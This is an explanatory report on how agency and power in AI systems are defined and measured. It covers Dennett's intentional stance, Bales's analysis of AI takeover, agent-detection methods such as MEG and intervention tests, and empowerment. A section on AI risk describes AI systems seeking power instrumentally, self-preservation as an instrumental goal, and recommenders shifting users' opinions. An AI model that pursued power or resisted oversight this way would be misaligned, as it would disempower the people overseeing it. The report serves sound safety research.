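# Agency and power in AI systems: how each is defined and measured, and whether they can be separated

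## What agency and power mean, and why one might separate them

Agency, in the narrow sense of goal-directedness, is the degree to which the pursuit of goals explains the behaviour of a system, such as an animal, a person, an organisation or a computer program. Power is the range of outcomes a system could bring about from its position, whatever it wants and whether or not it acts. The two often occur together, since most of the powerful things people deal with are other people and their institutions, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) frequently use one word for both. It matters for AI safety whether they really are two properties, and whether anyone can measure one in an AI system without also measuring the other, because a system with goals calls for different precautions from a system with a lot of power.

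Some simple cases separate agency from power. An avalanche can bury a village, but nobody explains its path by a goal. A thermostat has something like a goal, the set temperature, but it can only switch a boiler on and off. A chess program pursues a win from almost any position, more persistently than most human players, but it can affect only the pieces on the board. If a government gives a private citizen command of an army, the new commander has the same aims and competence (skill at choosing actions that achieve a given goal with given means) as the day before, but can now bring about outcomes that were previously out of reach.

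The last case also separates power from influence, which is the difference a system's actual behaviour makes to its environment. Until the commander gives an order, the army gives the commander a great deal of power but almost no influence, except over anyone who already behaves differently out of fear. The avalanche has enormous influence but hardly any power on the definition above, because the slope and the snow leave only one thing it can do. People would ordinarily call an avalanche powerful, but on this definition the size of a system's effects is a poor guide to its power.

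### Power as capacity

Philosophers commonly distinguish power to do something from power over someone. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses both notions to work out what people would lose if AI systems seized power. A person has power-to insofar as they can take a broad range of actions, and power-over insofar as they can get someone else to do what that person would not otherwise do. Power as a range of outcomes is a version of power-to, and it includes power-over when other people's actions are among the outcomes.

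Power-over need not harm anyone. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who sets the training and decides who plays where, with the team's consent and for the players' good. It would be odd to call those players disempowered. He reserves "domination" for illegitimate power-over, and his definition includes an ability to control people that nobody ever uses. He acknowledges that some will deny that unused power disempowers anyone. His list of losses also includes incapacitation, in which people can no longer build flourishing lives, and disenfranchisement, in which humanity no longer influences the course of civilisation.

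Bales follows earlier writers on AI takeover in using "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, such as money or control of computing or energy technology. The definition doesn't depend on the goals of whoever holds the power, so one can apply it to a system without knowing what the system wants, or whether it wants anything. Power in this sense is not quite the same as the range of outcomes a system can bring about. A machine that could arrange a tray of sand in a billion patterns would have a very wide range of outcomes but little power, because arranging sand doesn't help with most objectives. Formal measures of power differ in whether they count outcomes or weigh their usefulness.

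### Agency as the pursuit of goals

Goals are harder to identify than means because nobody can observe a goal directly. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) approached this problem through prediction, describing three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out what it is made of and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed. For example, almost anybody can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those wants given those beliefs. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this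 third strategy predicts reliably and extensively.

An obvious objection is that the strategy fits everything. Even a lectern can be described as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power. Everybody already knew that it would stay put, and chose the beliefs and desires to match. In chess, the attribution does help with prediction. A typical position allows many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering, and an observer who assumes that the player wants to win can rule out the rest without knowing how the player works inside.

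A subtler worry is that agency might be a name for the observer's ignorance. An engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning wants, and a physicist of unlimited ability could presumably do the same for a human being. Dennett replies that this physicist would still miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, and the market responds the same way to all of them. Describing what the broker wants and believes shows what these movements have in common. On this view, an observer is free to choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it then predicts is a matter of fact. The reply is convincing for stockbrokers, but the pattern in a thermostat's behavior is so slight that a purely physical description would miss little. Dennett himself treats the thermostat as about the most rudimentary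 case worth considering.

Dennett's criterion doesn't refer to the size of a system's effects, so it can be used to separate agency from power. His account of how systems can be believers to different degrees separates the two less clearly. To make a thermostat a richer believer, he gives it a kind of eye and ear, then has it choose the boiler fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. These additions make its beliefs more definite, but several also give it more power.

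Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, start from biology and ask for more than predictability. They set three conditions, all of which a system must meet:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, instead of relying on an observer to draw the line.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what passes between it and its environment.
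- Normativity: the system regulates its activity by goals or norms of its own, which it can fail to meet.

Gas in a container fails the first condition, because the container alone holds it together. A kitten whose mother warms it is an individual, and the warmth serves its needs, but the mother is the one acting. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease originate in that person but serve no norm. A bacterium that uses its own metabolism to swim in response to chemicals around it meets all the conditions.

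The second condition comes closest to power. Barandiaran and his co-authors consider counting a system as the source of an action if it supplies the energy, but find that this works badly for a gliding bird, which steers with slight movements of its wings while the wind supplies nearly all the energy. They also compare a person who falls off a cliff with one who dives from it. The physics of the two descents is almost the same except for a split second at the edge, when the diver controls the conditions of the interaction, and that brief control is enough to meet the condition. An agent on this account therefore needs some power, since a system that could alter nothing about its interaction with the world would fail the condition, but the amount can be tiny.

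Their third condition is stricter than goal-directedness. The norm has to arise from the system's own organisation, as the need to stay alive does in a bacterium. A thermostat's set temperature would not qualify, because the householder chooses it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, use a looser, four-part definition that separates having a goal from adapting to it. Under this definition, whether a thermostat is an agent depends on where the observer draws its boundary and what the observer accepts as a goal. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) draws the same distinction between strict and loose readings when it separates autonomy in ends from autonomy in means, where someone else specifies the goal. The looser reading is more useful for AI systems, since designers and users supply most of their goals and the main question is how far the behaviour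 serves those goals. Even on this reading, goals are hard to define. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, adopts the idea that agents are entities that act, perceive and pursue goals, and offers mathematical definitions of entity, action and perception, but leaves the pursuit of goals undefined.

### One word for both

Some authors use "agency" to mean what this report calls power. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that AI systems could strip people of agency even while doing exactly what people intend. They write of "power or agency over the world" as if the terms were interchangeable, and they describe real-world agency as the capacity to affect the world causally. They distinguish this from what psychologists call the sense of agency, the feeling of being in control, which a person might keep while the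 capacity shrinks. Most of this could be restated as a claim about human power without changing its meaning. But they also worry that AI systems will reshape what people want, which concerns goals. Because they use "agency" for both, it is hard to tell whether a given argument shows that people would lose power or that their goals would change.

More often, a definition combines the two properties. Abel and his co-authors describe agency as a capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. A John Templeton Foundation report on biology (2023) describes it as the capacity to make goal-directed changes to oneself and one's environment. Under either definition, the citizen becomes more of an agent by taking command of the army, even though the citizen's goals have not changed. The forum post *decomposing agency capabilities without desires* explicitly includes "implementation capacity" as a component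 of agency, alongside goals, situational awareness and planning.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) starts from a capacity to act upon the world and divides it into seven dimensions: goal-directedness, representation, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. Most of these are closer to competence than to means. A profile across the seven can therefore rate a robot vacuum cleaner as more agentic than a speck of dust drifting in the same room, even if the two follow similar paths.

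This ambiguity causes practical problems for detecting agents. *Detecting agents and subagents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a slice of space and time around the moment when somebody switches on a superintelligent AI. It defines the agent as the part of that slice that someone concerned with the future would find most valuable to know about or change. A commenter objected that this was "really a definition of powerful things". The objection seems right, because snow about to break loose above a village would also score well. The post acknowledges that its definition may pick out things other than agents, but says that anything it picked out would at least be important. One conceivable correction is to subtract a system's power from its measured agency and call the remainder its "relative agency".

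### Why the difference matters for AI risk

An AI system could gain great power in three ways. It could seek power as a means to some other goal, seek it as an end in itself, or gain it without aiming to, for instance because people hand it over.

Most of the debate has been about power as a means. Bales sets out the argument in two steps. First, some AI systems will be goal-driven, either because developers find that useful or because training happens to produce such systems. Second, power helps with many goals, so many of those systems will have a reason to acquire it. The second step relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that different final goals give reason to seek the same means. Bales guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, and the argument depends on the goal. For example, a chess program whose goal concerns only the current game has no use for money. But where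 the argument holds, a system has agency before it gains power, so a good measure of agency could give warning while the system is still weak. The same is true of a system that has power as a final goal, though that case does not depend on instrumental convergence.

An AI system can also gain power without seeking it, and such a system may have very little agency. People could install AI systems throughout the economy and the armed forces simply because they are useful. Mitelut and his co-authors argue that human control could dwindle in this way without any AI seeking power. Power that people have given to AI systems could also help one that seeks more, and Bales reports that those who take a takeover seriously count it among the reasons an attempt might succeed.

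A test for goals would therefore miss the danger of a logistics system that has almost no goals but whose failure could halt a country's food supply. A confined system with very ambitious goals would likewise pass a test for power. The remedies also differ, since limiting access reduces the danger from the logistics system but does not change the confined system's goals. No one could tell from a single score combining agency and power which kind of system they had.

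### The formal vocabulary

Measures of agency and power use a few mathematical tools. A **policy** is the rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses actions given what it observes. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* gives a thermostat's policy as the simplest kind, a rule without memory that compares the current temperature with the set point and heats or cools accordingly. A **utility function** represents a goal by assigning numbers to outcomes, such as 1 for every minute the room is within a degree of 20°C and 0 for every other minute. When outcomes are uncertain, the expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

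A **Markov decision process** describes the situation in which a policy operates. It specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the probability of every next state, and the reward for what happens. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. For the thermostat, the states might be cold, comfortable and hot, and the actions boiler on and boiler off. If heating a cold room makes it comfortable nine times in ten, then P(comfortable | cold, on) = 0.9. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

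Defined this way, power and agency seem to depend on different things: power on the current state, the available actions and what they lead to, and agency on how the policy relates to some utility function. Taking command of an army changes the commander's state, the actions available and their consequences, but not the commander's utility function.

A **causal model** represents the world as a set of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and a rule that determines each variable from its causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks the questions such models can help answer in three levels: what tends to occur together (boilers tend to run in cold rooms), what happens under intervention (somebody forces the boiler on), and what would have happened otherwise (if the boiler had stayed off last night). The AI laboratory DeepMind (2022) uses causal models to characterise agents as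 systems that adapt their behaviour when the influence of their actions on the world changes. If an electrician rewired the boiler's switch so that "on" cooled the room, a person would soon reverse how they used it, but an ordinary thermostat would keep making a cold room colder.

**Entropy** measures uncertainty in **bits**. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

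H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among eight equally likely options has 3 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result.

In Dennett's chess example, suppose a position has 32 legal moves and an observer who doesn't know the player's purpose considers them all equally likely. The entropy is then 5 bits. If assuming that the player wants to win narrows the field to six equally likely moves, about 2.6 bits remain, so the assumption has removed about 2.4. A thermostat that can only switch on or off starts with at most 1 bit, so an assumption about its goal can remove at most 1 bit per choice, however reliably it keeps to the set temperature. An agency score in bits can therefore rise with the number of options without any change in how reliably the system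 pursues its goal.

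## Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

Dennett's criterion suggests a way to measure agency. An observer records what a system does, predicts that behaviour first by assuming the system pursues some goal and then without that assumption, and compares the accuracy of the two predictions. The more the assumed goal improves the prediction, the more goal-directed the system is. Researchers must still decide which goals to consider, how many mistakes to expect from a system that pursues them, and how to describe the system without a goal. Their answers differ enough that the same system can count as an agent under one method but not another.

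### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. A device description gives a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent description gives a function that the system optimises. Any system can be described in both ways, so the method estimates which description works better for a given observer. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain its parabolic path, while Newton's laws predict it. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. AlphaGo contains a network that can play go at a high level without searching ahead. Describing that network as a device requires listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, but the agent description, "it wants to win at go", takes a few words.

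The inputs are a record of what the system observed and did, a set of device rules, a set of goals, and a model of the environment. The computation has three steps:

1. For each device rule, calculate the probability of the recorded actions given the recorded observations. Average these probabilities, weighting each rule by its prior probability.
2. For each goal, work out the best actions in every situation. Assume that an agent with this goal takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Average over all values of ε from 0 to 1, and then over the goals.
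3. Give "device" and "agent" a prior probability of ½ each and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)]

The output is the probability that the system is an agent. Since ε can be large, a system that makes many mistakes can still qualify as an agent.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where they could steer a triangle along any path. The only goals they considered were reaching each balloon. Their devices' next move depended on the last move and the kind of cell ahead, which gives 24 possible contexts and about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The table shows the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability, so a lower number means a better prediction.

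| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.49 | 92.14 |
| The same path, with agents allowed to change goals | 64.49 | 30.30 |
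| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The method classifies the simple paths sensibly, but its numbers need careful interpretation. The direct route to the magenta balloon favours "agent" by about 940 to 1, and the roundabout route to the blue one by about 98,000 to 1. The triangle was less efficient on the roundabout route, but the route was long and the balloon hard to reach, so there was more evidence of a goal. A high probability of "agent" therefore means that the observer can be confident that a goal helps to explain the path, not that the system pursues the goal well. "Device" can also get a high probability when neither description predicts the path well, as with the random path, where its probability is 0.92.

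Whether the triangle looks like an agent on the path with a change of goal depends heavily on the observer's idea of an agent. It looks like a device if agents must keep one goal throughout, but overwhelmingly like an agent if they can occasionally switch.

The choice of prior raises a similar but larger problem. In principle, one could give every computable device a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. But one of these programs could contain a general planner, which works out what an agent with a given goal would do. Describing an agent as a device would then take at most a fixed number of extra bits. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time, which would lower the weight of devices that plan this way. Since their agents are not penalised for planning, however, nearly everything might then look like an agent, so they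 suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate. These adjustments are reasonable, but nothing about the observed system determines how large they should be.

### Changing what actions do

A rock may happen to be exactly the right size and in the right place to block a pipe. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that a method based only on what a system actually does may misclassify such a rock as an agent. They add that if a system makes only a single two-way choice, describing its behaviour by a goal can hardly be shorter than describing the behaviour directly. Their solution is to test experimentally whether a system meets DeepMind's definition of an agent, which is a system that adapts when the effects of its actions change. A firm that learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price would probably change its prices, but the rock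 would stay the same size if somebody widened the pipe. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* adopts this definition under the name "functional agency", because it concerns what a system does rather than whether it experiences anything.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right (D), which affects where it ends up (X), which affects whether it gets the cheese (U). The causal graph is

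D → X → U.

The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slides to the opposite one otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left the chance is 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese will go right, but so will a clockwork mouse that can only turn right.

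To tell them apart, an experimenter changes p or q and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change. Lowering q to 0.1 swaps the two chances, so the cheese-seeking mouse starts going left. Lowering p to 0.25 instead has the same effect, because the mouse then usually slides the wrong way. If the experimenter makes both changes, going right is best again. The clockwork mouse goes right in every case.

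These experiments show that the mouse's choice depends on its consequences, but the mouse could still care about its position for its own sake. The experimenter can check this by breaking the link between X and U, for example by handing out cheese by lottery. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. The experimenter can also break the link between D and X, so that the mouse's choice no longer affects anything. If the mouse still responds to the location of the cheese, it does so for some reason other than getting it. Kenton and colleagues turn these checks into an algorithm that takes the results of all such interventions and returns a graph with the decisions and utilities labelled.

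"Discovering Agents" proves that the graph is correct under some strong assumptions. The experimenter must be able to impose any deterministic relation between a variable and its causes, and every agent must respond optimally to every change. A real mouse that wanted cheese but was slow to learn about ice could fail the test, so the test partly measures competence. The test is much less sensitive to power. Suppose the ice is originally so slippery that the mouse's choices make no difference (p = 0.5). The mouse then has no power to get the cheese, but the test will still identify it as an agent if it adapts when the experimenter makes the ice less slippery.

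The thermostat with the rewired boiler fails the test, but the thermostat together with its design process passes, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and his co-authors treat reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy from rewards, in the same way. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally is not once training has stopped. They regard this as an insight into where simple agents get their goal-directedness. It also means that an observer must decide whether to include the creation process before applying the test.

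The test can find goal-directed influence that a designer has overlooked. One proposal for stopping recommender systems from nudging users towards extreme views was to reward the systems for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. A graph of this arrangement seemed to show no incentive to change the user's opinions. But engineers commonly fit such models to past click data, so a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predicted clicks, and through them the recommender's policy. By the standard of adaptation, the recommender is influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

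The algorithm can also miscount agents. If a robot and a human share the same utility, it treats all their decisions as belonging to one agent. Its output is always yes or no, so it cannot rank systems by how goal-directed they are.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace this verdict with a number. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better a system's actions can be predicted by assuming it pursues a utility function than by assuming it chooses at random. They object to the intervention test partly because someone must label certain variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as mechanisms. They show that the same mouse counts as an agent in a graph with these labels but not in an equivalent graph without them. MEG needs only an ordinary causal model and a guess about which variables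 are decisions.

Predicting an imperfect system requires some idea of what imperfect pursuit of a goal looks like. For any level of expected utility that a system could achieve, MEG uses the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and how well it does. For a single decision, these policies have the form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]),

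where d is an action and s is what the system observes. The number β is called the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the policy is completely random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. A negative β describes a system that tends to choose badly.

Writing π for the system's actual policy, Pa_D for what it observes when making decision D, and |dom(D)| for the number of options it then has, the definition is

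MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π [ Σ_D ( log π_β(D | Pa_D) − log(1 / |dom(D)|) ) ].

In words, one finds the β that best predicts the actual behaviour, and subtracts the score of a prediction that treats all options as equally likely. (For some complicated decision problems the set of most random policies is larger than this form covers, but for Markov decision processes the formula is exact.)

The worked example is another mouse, this time with no ice. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting β satisfies e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)) = 0.8, so β = ln 2, or about 0.69. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves under this model is

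0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50,

compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for a random guess. The mouse's MEG is therefore 0.19, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, which is exactly 1 bit.

#### Formal properties

MEG ranges from 0, for a completely random policy, to the sum over all decisions of log |dom(D)|, which a system reaches if its policy is the only optimal one. If two of four options are tied for best, always taking one of them scores only 1 bit out of a possible 2. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy is directed at a goal rather than random, and a larger decision problem allows more evidence. This makes sense for a measure of evidence, but it means that MEG still depends on the number of options, as in the chess and thermostat examples.

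Replacing U with aU + b does not change MEG, as long as a is not 0. This matters because the units of a utility function are arbitrary. If β were fixed at 1, the perfect mouse's moves would have an average log-probability of −0.13 under the original utilities and −0.018 under doubled ones, so the mouse would seem to want the cheese more because of a change in notation. Fitting β avoids this, since doubling the utilities halves the best-fitting β. Because a can also be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese has the same MEG with respect to getting it as one that always runs towards it. The score alone doesn't distinguish the two mice, although making it negative for policies that do worse than chance would fix this.

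Finally, MEG is 0 whenever the system's decisions cannot affect the utility, because all policies then do equally well and the most random of them simply chooses at random. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test this property with a mouse that looks for cheese where there is none. Wandering at random then works as well as any other strategy, so they argue that the definition is too permissive and makes an agent goal-directed toward anything outside its influence. They make a similar point about a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes.

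The formula does not support this reading, though the informal definition may invite it. In either case the only available prediction is a random one, and subtracting the random baseline leaves 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the maximum here, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed, which is true but harmless. The opposite problem seems more serious. A caged mouse that would do anything to reach some cheese outside has a MEG of 0 with respect to that cheese while the cage is shut. A positive MEG therefore requires at least some power over the goal, whereas the intervention test could detect the mouse's aim by opening the cage.

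#### When nobody knows the goal

When an observer suspects that a system has a goal but doesn't know what it is, MEG takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. In the cheese example, rescaling a utility function makes no difference, so there are effectively only three to try: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese and being indifferent. The class must exclude arbitrary preferences about the system's own actions. Otherwise every deterministic policy would get the maximum score, because each is perfect for the goal of doing exactly what it does. A high score also leaves the goal uncertain. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which uses MEG in an argument about human override, notes that the measure shows only that behaviour is close to maximising some utility function, which may not be the agent's own.

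MacDermott and his co-authors also consider systems whose decisions can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate variables. If knowing the decisions doesn't help predict the outcome once those variables are known, they prove that the system is at least as goal-directed towards the variables as towards the outcome, provided the observer allows all utility functions over the variables. For instance, a system that is working towards something next week must also appear to be working towards something tomorrow. This makes measurement easier, because nobody has to wait for the distant outcome, but it also means that MEG cannot distinguish a means from a final goal in such cases.

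#### The algorithm and the experiments

In a Markov decision process the system makes many decisions in sequence, and the value of an action depends on what the system will do later. When the utility function is known, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a guess for β.
2. Work backwards from the last decision, assigning each action the value Q_t(d | s) = E[U_t + (1/β) log Σ_d′ exp(β · Q_(t+1)(d′ | s′))]. The logarithm is a softened version of "the value of the best next action" that allows for later mistakes.
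3. Form the policy that chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q_t).
4. Compare the expected utility of this policy with that of the actual system. Raise β if the actual system does better, and lower it if the system does worse.
5. Repeat until the two match, and then calculate MEG from the formula.

Prediction accuracy has a single peak as β varies, so this procedure finds the right value, though for a perfect policy β keeps growing and the score approaches its limit. If the utility function is unknown, the algorithm represents it with a neural network and adjusts the network along with β. Accuracy may then have several peaks, so the result is only a lower bound on the true MEG. Both cases require the ability to run policies in the environment, and a record of past behaviour is not enough.

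MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff that runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind also pushes it up one square. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

One experiment measured MEG for policies that were optimal except for a proportion ε of their moves. With respect to the true reward, MEG fell from 2.4 at ε = 0.1 to 0.20 at ε = 0.5, and was close to 0 from ε = 0.6 upwards. With respect to the best utility function the network could find, MEG was higher, but fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then to about 0.1 over the same values of ε. As one would hope, more erratic behaviour scored as less goal-directed, whichever goal it was measured against.

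The first drop is strikingly large, since the fully optimal policy for a one-square goal scored 37.8. A likely explanation is that MEG uses a single β, which implies that a system makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas these policies were as prone to stray next to the cliff as anywhere else. If so, a system that pursues a goal strongly but slips at random can get a very low score for that goal.

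The other experiment used optimal policies and made the goal easier by extending it over more squares.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG, true reward | MEG, best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and his co-authors report that MEG with respect to the true reward decreases as the task becomes easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal. The scores follow this pattern overall, but rise slightly from three squares to four. The scores in the last column stay high because an optimal system heads for the nearest goal squares, and so looks strongly directed at a narrower goal than the one it was given. For a one-square goal, the network gave a lower score than the true reward did, which is consistent with the algorithm giving only a lower bound. The experiments were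 small, run on a laptop in a single toy environment, and the method may well be intractable for large systems.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that MEG could handle even a second mouse. If two mice compete for the cheese and watch each other, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and each has to model the other's model of itself. The usual methods take exponentially longer as the number of possible decisions grows. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property, and that a measure of it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. The difficulty is real, but it doesn't establish that conclusion. If the other mouse's policy is fixed, one can treat that mouse as part of the environment and calculate MEG as before. Dennett could also accept that MEG measures how well a model fits a system, because he regards the quality of that fit as a fact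 about the system. Their more serious objection is that nobody has a principled way to specify the goal, for example whether the mouse wants this cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry.

### The lookup table

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, a post on an online forum, describes two players of noughts and crosses. One searches through the possible continuations to find its best move. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. Intuitively, only the searching player pursues a goal, but the two play identically if the table contains the moves the search would find. *Agents and Devices* and MEG depend only on behaviour, so each must give the two players the same score.

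Changing the rules of the game can distinguish the searching player from the table only if the table doesn't cover the new rules. If three in a row now loses, the searching player will work out new moves and a table made for the original rules will not. But somebody could make a larger table that also takes the rules as an input. Noughts and crosses has at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements of the board, so a table that covered a thousand variants of the rules would need fewer than 20 million entries. An experimenter who tried only those variants could not tell it from the searching player. More generally, for any finite set of tests, some table passes them all. Considering how the table was created, as Kenton and his co-authors recommend, sensibly explains where its apparent goal came from (whoever filled it in presumably wanted to win), but doesn't reveal how the table works.

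The table is as good at winning as the searching player in the situations it covers, and a table that ran a weapon would be as dangerous as a planner that ran one. They differ in situations that nobody has tested. *grokking the intentional stance*, another forum post, argues that predicting behaviour in new situations requires a model that mirrors the behaviour's actual causes, and so requires assumptions about how the system works inside. MEG has a related weakness, because it measures prediction only over the situations that a system usually encounters. MacDermott and his co-authors acknowledge that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different parts of the environment.

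In practice, a system's size limits how it could be producing its behaviour. No machine could store a move for every chess position, so a program that plays well in positions it has never encountered must be computing its moves. This is decent evidence against a pure lookup table, but it doesn't show that the program plans. AlphaGo's network, for example, plays Go well without searching. Predicting what a system would do in a genuinely new situation therefore calls for evidence about its internals as well as its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines the two.

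### Distance from an ideal agent

In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) proposes to define an ideal agent and measure how far a given system is from it. The aim is to detect mesa-optimisers, learned systems that pursue their own objectives inside a larger trained system. The ideal agent combines curiosity with empowerment. Curiosity leads it to seek situations it predicts badly, and empowerment is the greatest amount of information its actions can carry into what it later senses.

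To compute the distance, one finds a reward function that would produce the system's behaviour if maximised, and another that corresponds to the ideal agent. STARC, an existing method for comparing reward functions, puts both into a standard form by removing differences that don't affect which policy is best and bringing the rewards to a common scale. A smaller distance between the standardised functions means more agency.

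Kapelko's preprint proposes this distance but reports no experiments and does not calculate it for any system. The "empirical evidence" mentioned in the abstract is a table that assigns six instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, to curiosity or empowerment by inspection. Kapelko also claims that the ideal function is smooth and convex, and infers that agency is likely to emerge spontaneously in training. But the preprint does not prove convexity, and the function may not be smooth. The definition of empowerment involves taking a maximum, and the maximum of smooth functions can have corners (the larger of x and −x is |x|, which has a corner at 0).

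Even if someone repaired the mathematics, the distance would measure something other than goal-directedness. Kapelko holds that a system whose behaviour follows from a short formula is not an agent, whereas Orseau and colleagues treat a short description in terms of a goal as a sign of agency. And because empowerment is part of the ideal, a chess program that played only to win, without trying to keep its options open, could be far from the ideal, while a system that accumulated options for no further purpose might be close to it.

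## Measuring power

Measuring a system's power requires a description of which actions are available to it and what each would lead to, but not a guess about what the system wants. Researchers have developed several numerical measures based on such descriptions. The measures vary in which differences between outcomes count, whether the holder is assumed to use the power well, and how other agents are treated.

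### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005, borrowing an idea from communication engineering. The capacity of a telephone line is the greatest amount of information it can carry. Empowerment is the capacity of the world when treated as a line, with the system's actions at one end and its later observations at the other. Someone who saw only the observations could work out a lot about the actions if different actions reliably led to different observations, but nothing if the actions made no difference.

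Mutual information expresses this as a number. For actions A and a later observation O, it is

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A),

where H(O) is the entropy of the observation and H(O | A) is the entropy that remains, on average, once one knows the actions. Empowerment over n steps, in the form that Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, attribute to Klyubin and his co-authors, is

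E = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ).

The maximum runs over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions.

A robot on a grid can see which square it is on. At each step it can stay put or move one square up, down, left or right, but if a wall is in the way it stays where it is. In the open, it can reach 5 squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner it can reach only 3, which gives 1.58 bits. Over two steps it can reach 13 squares in the open and 6 from a corner, which gives 3.70 and 2.58 bits. With walls on all four sides, its empowerment is 0 bits. These results follow a rule in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) that actions with no effect give 0 bits and perfect control over N distinguishable states gives log₂ N bits.

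Unreliable actions lower empowerment. The mouse on the icy floor reaches the square it chose with probability p = 0.75, so its empowerment over its position is 1 − H(0.25), or about 0.19 bits. If p is 0.5, the mouse's choice has no effect on where it ends up, and its empowerment is 0. If p is 0.25, empowerment rises back to about 0.19 bits, because a mouse that usually slides the wrong way can steer by choosing the opposite direction.

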